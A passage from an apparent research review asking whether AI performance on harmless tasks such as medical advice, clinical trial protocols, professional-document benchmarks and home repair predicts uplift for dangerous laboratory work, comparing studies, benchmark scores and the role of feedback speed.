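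The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Some users noticed errors and steered the conversation away from them.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. This is a reason to doubt that simulated beginners can replace real ones in laboratory studies.

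The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced all three models they tested. They say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it. Participants also earned only £2.25 each for thinking about somebody else's symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe their own more fully.

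A newer model did help people in a different trial. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot in which some of the 500 participants had a leading model from early 2025 to help with general office tasks. Those with the model scored 25% more points on average. The gain in quality came from two tasks, monitoring and technical drafting. People with the model were faster but no better at interpreting information for others, and the model made no significant difference to planning and prioritising work.

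The results may differ from those of the medical trial partly because the model was newer. The tasks probably matter too, because the three where the model helped involved closed questions about data, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention. The lack of benefit on planning is less certain than it looks, because AI graders marked the answers and agreed less with human graders on that task than on the others.

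### Clinical research and who grades it

Writing a clinical trial protocol is closer to Anthropic's virus-planning trials, in which biologists also produced a long technical document for experts to grade. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes an experiment by Markey and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote sections of trial protocols. The sections scored over 80% for relevance and medical terminology but 40% or less for clinical logic and for transparency and references, so a reader who judged them by their vocabulary would have greatly overrated them.

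The weak scores rose to about 80% once the researchers connected GPT-4 to regulatory guidance and a registry of trials. Much of what appeared to be poor clinical reasoning was therefore a lack of reference material, and a test without retrieval would have underestimated the model's ability. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may need less help.

Models can also check research. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models judged whether 139 abstracts met a standard for reporting trials and agreed with expert assessors nearly 85% of the time. The standard covers only whether an abstract contains the required information, so the abstract of a badly designed trial could still meet it.

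The reliability of results like these depends on the grading. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, researchers had models write documents for cancer patients with and without an example of the desired style. The example improved automatic scores for all eight models. Clinicians assessed only one of the models, on only 25 cases, and found that the example doubled the share of documents with at least one critical error and shifted the errors from language to facts. An evaluator who relied on the automatic scores would have chosen the more dangerous prompt.

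*Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) had GPT-4o review the statistical plans of real trials, then had ChatGPT and Grok grade the reviews. One grader came from the same product as the model under test, so good marks from it would be weak evidence. *ProCARE* (2026), which automates clinical studies, has a better grading method. Three clinicians and two statisticians grade its work on 36 liver-cancer studies without knowing which system produced it. The clinicians check, among other things, whether the claims go further than the data allow. A panel assessing biological protocols could divide the work the same way.

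### Professional work across 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on ordinary expert tasks. It includes 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, such as nurses, lawyers and engineers, who had 14 years of experience on average. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which.

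When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI now uses an internal second version of the test. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists that version among the charts for OpenAI's November 2026 models.

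A score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the human's version in 15.1% of comparisons, not that 84.9% of the work was correct. Human graders agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. Graders also considered presentation, and Claude Opus 4.1 came first partly because its documents looked good, although GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

The test leaves out most of what makes laboratory work hard. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual work, tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, and communication between people. Each prompt also contains all the necessary context, and performance fell when they removed some of it.

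The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx test to restore that missing difficulty. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, an agent gets up to eight hours per task and must find the facts itself, in one case by searching about 2,000 files on a private equity deal. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of the tasks. GDPx also has different tasks from GDPval and requires an agent to succeed outright rather than please a grader, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to missing context alone.

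Safeguards interfered even with this professional work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Without those three fields, Astra moves from third place to first. But filters cannot be the main reason the scores are so low. The test has eleven equally weighted fields, so even if Opus 5.5 had scored zero in the three filtered fields, its average in the other eight would be only 16.5%.

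### One new model on harmless and harmful tests

If ordinary expert tasks were a good guide to dangerous skill, a new model should improve on both at about the same time. GPT-6 Astra shows how far the two can diverge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares it with its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
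| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ExploitBench (software exploits) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Someone who followed only the health and life-science scores would have seen almost no progress, even though the model's ability to exploit recent software flaws rose sevenfold. The business-workflow score would have given some warning, but an evaluator probably could not have known in advance which harmless test to watch.

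Two tests of professional work gave opposite results for Astra. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra was slightly better than its predecessor at reasoning over professional documents, meeting every criterion on 31% of attempts against 27%. But on the company's own version of GDPval, Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, which means it would win roughly 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took about 24 turns per task and the older model took 45, so Astra may have rated lower because it did less work on each task, not because it was less skilled.

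### Home repair and the six features

Olvera's comparison of biology with plumbing is an analogy based on how people learn both, rather than an experimental result, and everyday-task benchmarks do not test it. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* reports that one such benchmark, OpenAI's LifeVal, covers care, health, education, household paperwork, money, shopping and government services. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on it and GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. That is a large improvement at planning everyday tasks, but it does not show whether a person could follow the model's instructions while doing a repair. Outsiders also do not have the full set of tasks or the scoring code.

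Still, repair is a useful analogy because its differences from laboratory work are easy to identify. The table compares it with the other tasks on six features. The entries are rough judgements, and individual tasks vary a lot.

| Feature | Medical advice | Trial protocol or business document | Home repair | Weapons-related laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Few | Many, but the writer can go back and correct them | Usually few | Many |
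| Speed of feedback | Hours to weeks | Months, unless a reviewer finds the fault first | Minutes | Often days or weeks |
| Cost of an error | Possibly a death | Wasted money or harm to patients | Usually small, except with gas or electricity | Lost time and materials, and danger to the worker |
| Manual skill | None | None | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Public instructions | Plentiful | Plentiful | Plentiful, often on video | Plentiful for ordinary techniques, lacking for some harmful steps |
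| Checking success | Needs a doctor | Needs experts | Easy | Needs instruments and training |

Home repair is the only harmless task in the table that needs manual skill, but it also has the quickest feedback and is the easiest to check. Documents have many dependent steps and need expert review, but they involve no bench work. An evaluator who wants a harmless task with all six features has to use laboratory work.

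### A leaking tap and a dead cell culture

Speed of feedback matters so much because it determines how much time each mistake wastes. Suppose a tap leaks for one of eight equally likely reasons, and the owner tries one fix at a time. If each fix takes 15 minutes to try, the owner needs 4.5 attempts on average, or a little over an hour, and can fix the leak without understanding how taps work.

If a cell culture dies, again with eight possible causes, and each attempt takes five days to show a result, the same search takes about 22 days on average and up to 40.

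A model that correctly narrows the list to four causes reduces the average to 2.5 attempts. That saves the tap's owner half an hour and the person with the culture ten days. If the model wrongly leaves out the real cause, working through its list wastes an hour on the tap or 20 days on the culture. Good and bad advice therefore both matter far more when feedback is slow. In the laboratory trial, people with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, so some of the advice must have been good.

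The calculation overstates how well beginners would do, because it assumes that they can list the possible causes and change one thing at a time. A person can see where a tap leaks, but a dead culture can look the same whatever killed it. The culture may also have two faults at once. Correcting only one would still leave it dead, so a beginner who tried each correction separately might wrongly rule out both causes.

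An experienced worker can recover most of the lost time by starting eight cultures at the same time, each with one change, and comparing them after five days. But this works only if the cultures are otherwise identical, which takes consistent technique that a beginner may not have.

### Which conclusions carry over

In the medical trial, a model's own score was a poor guide to what its users achieved. The same should hold for beginners in a laboratory, who also have to describe a problem and choose among suggestions. Beginners have the added difficulty of first noticing what is wrong, whereas participants in the trial had every symptom in writing and still left some out.

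It is less clear how far this applies to trained biologists, who know better what to report. But expertise does not guarantee good use of a model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The finding that chatbots brought no benefit does not carry over to dangerous tasks, because it depends on models from 2024 and on common illnesses that people could look up or recognise for themselves.

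High scores on professional documents make it more plausible that a model could write a convincing plan for a harmful project, but they are weak evidence that the plan would work. A grader can prefer a document without carrying out what it describes, and GPT-4's clinical trial protocols show that good terminology can accompany poor logic.

Failure at home repair would be more informative than success. If people using a model spent an afternoon making quick attempts to mend a tap and still failed because they had trouble describing the problem or following the advice, we should expect them to struggle with a laboratory culture that allows one attempt every five days. If they succeeded, it might be because quick feedback let them recover from bad advice. Researchers could test this at little expense by having some participants wait several days to learn whether each repair had worked. If the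 model's users failed much more often with the delay, their success without it would have depended on quick feedback and would be a poor guide to slower laboratory work.
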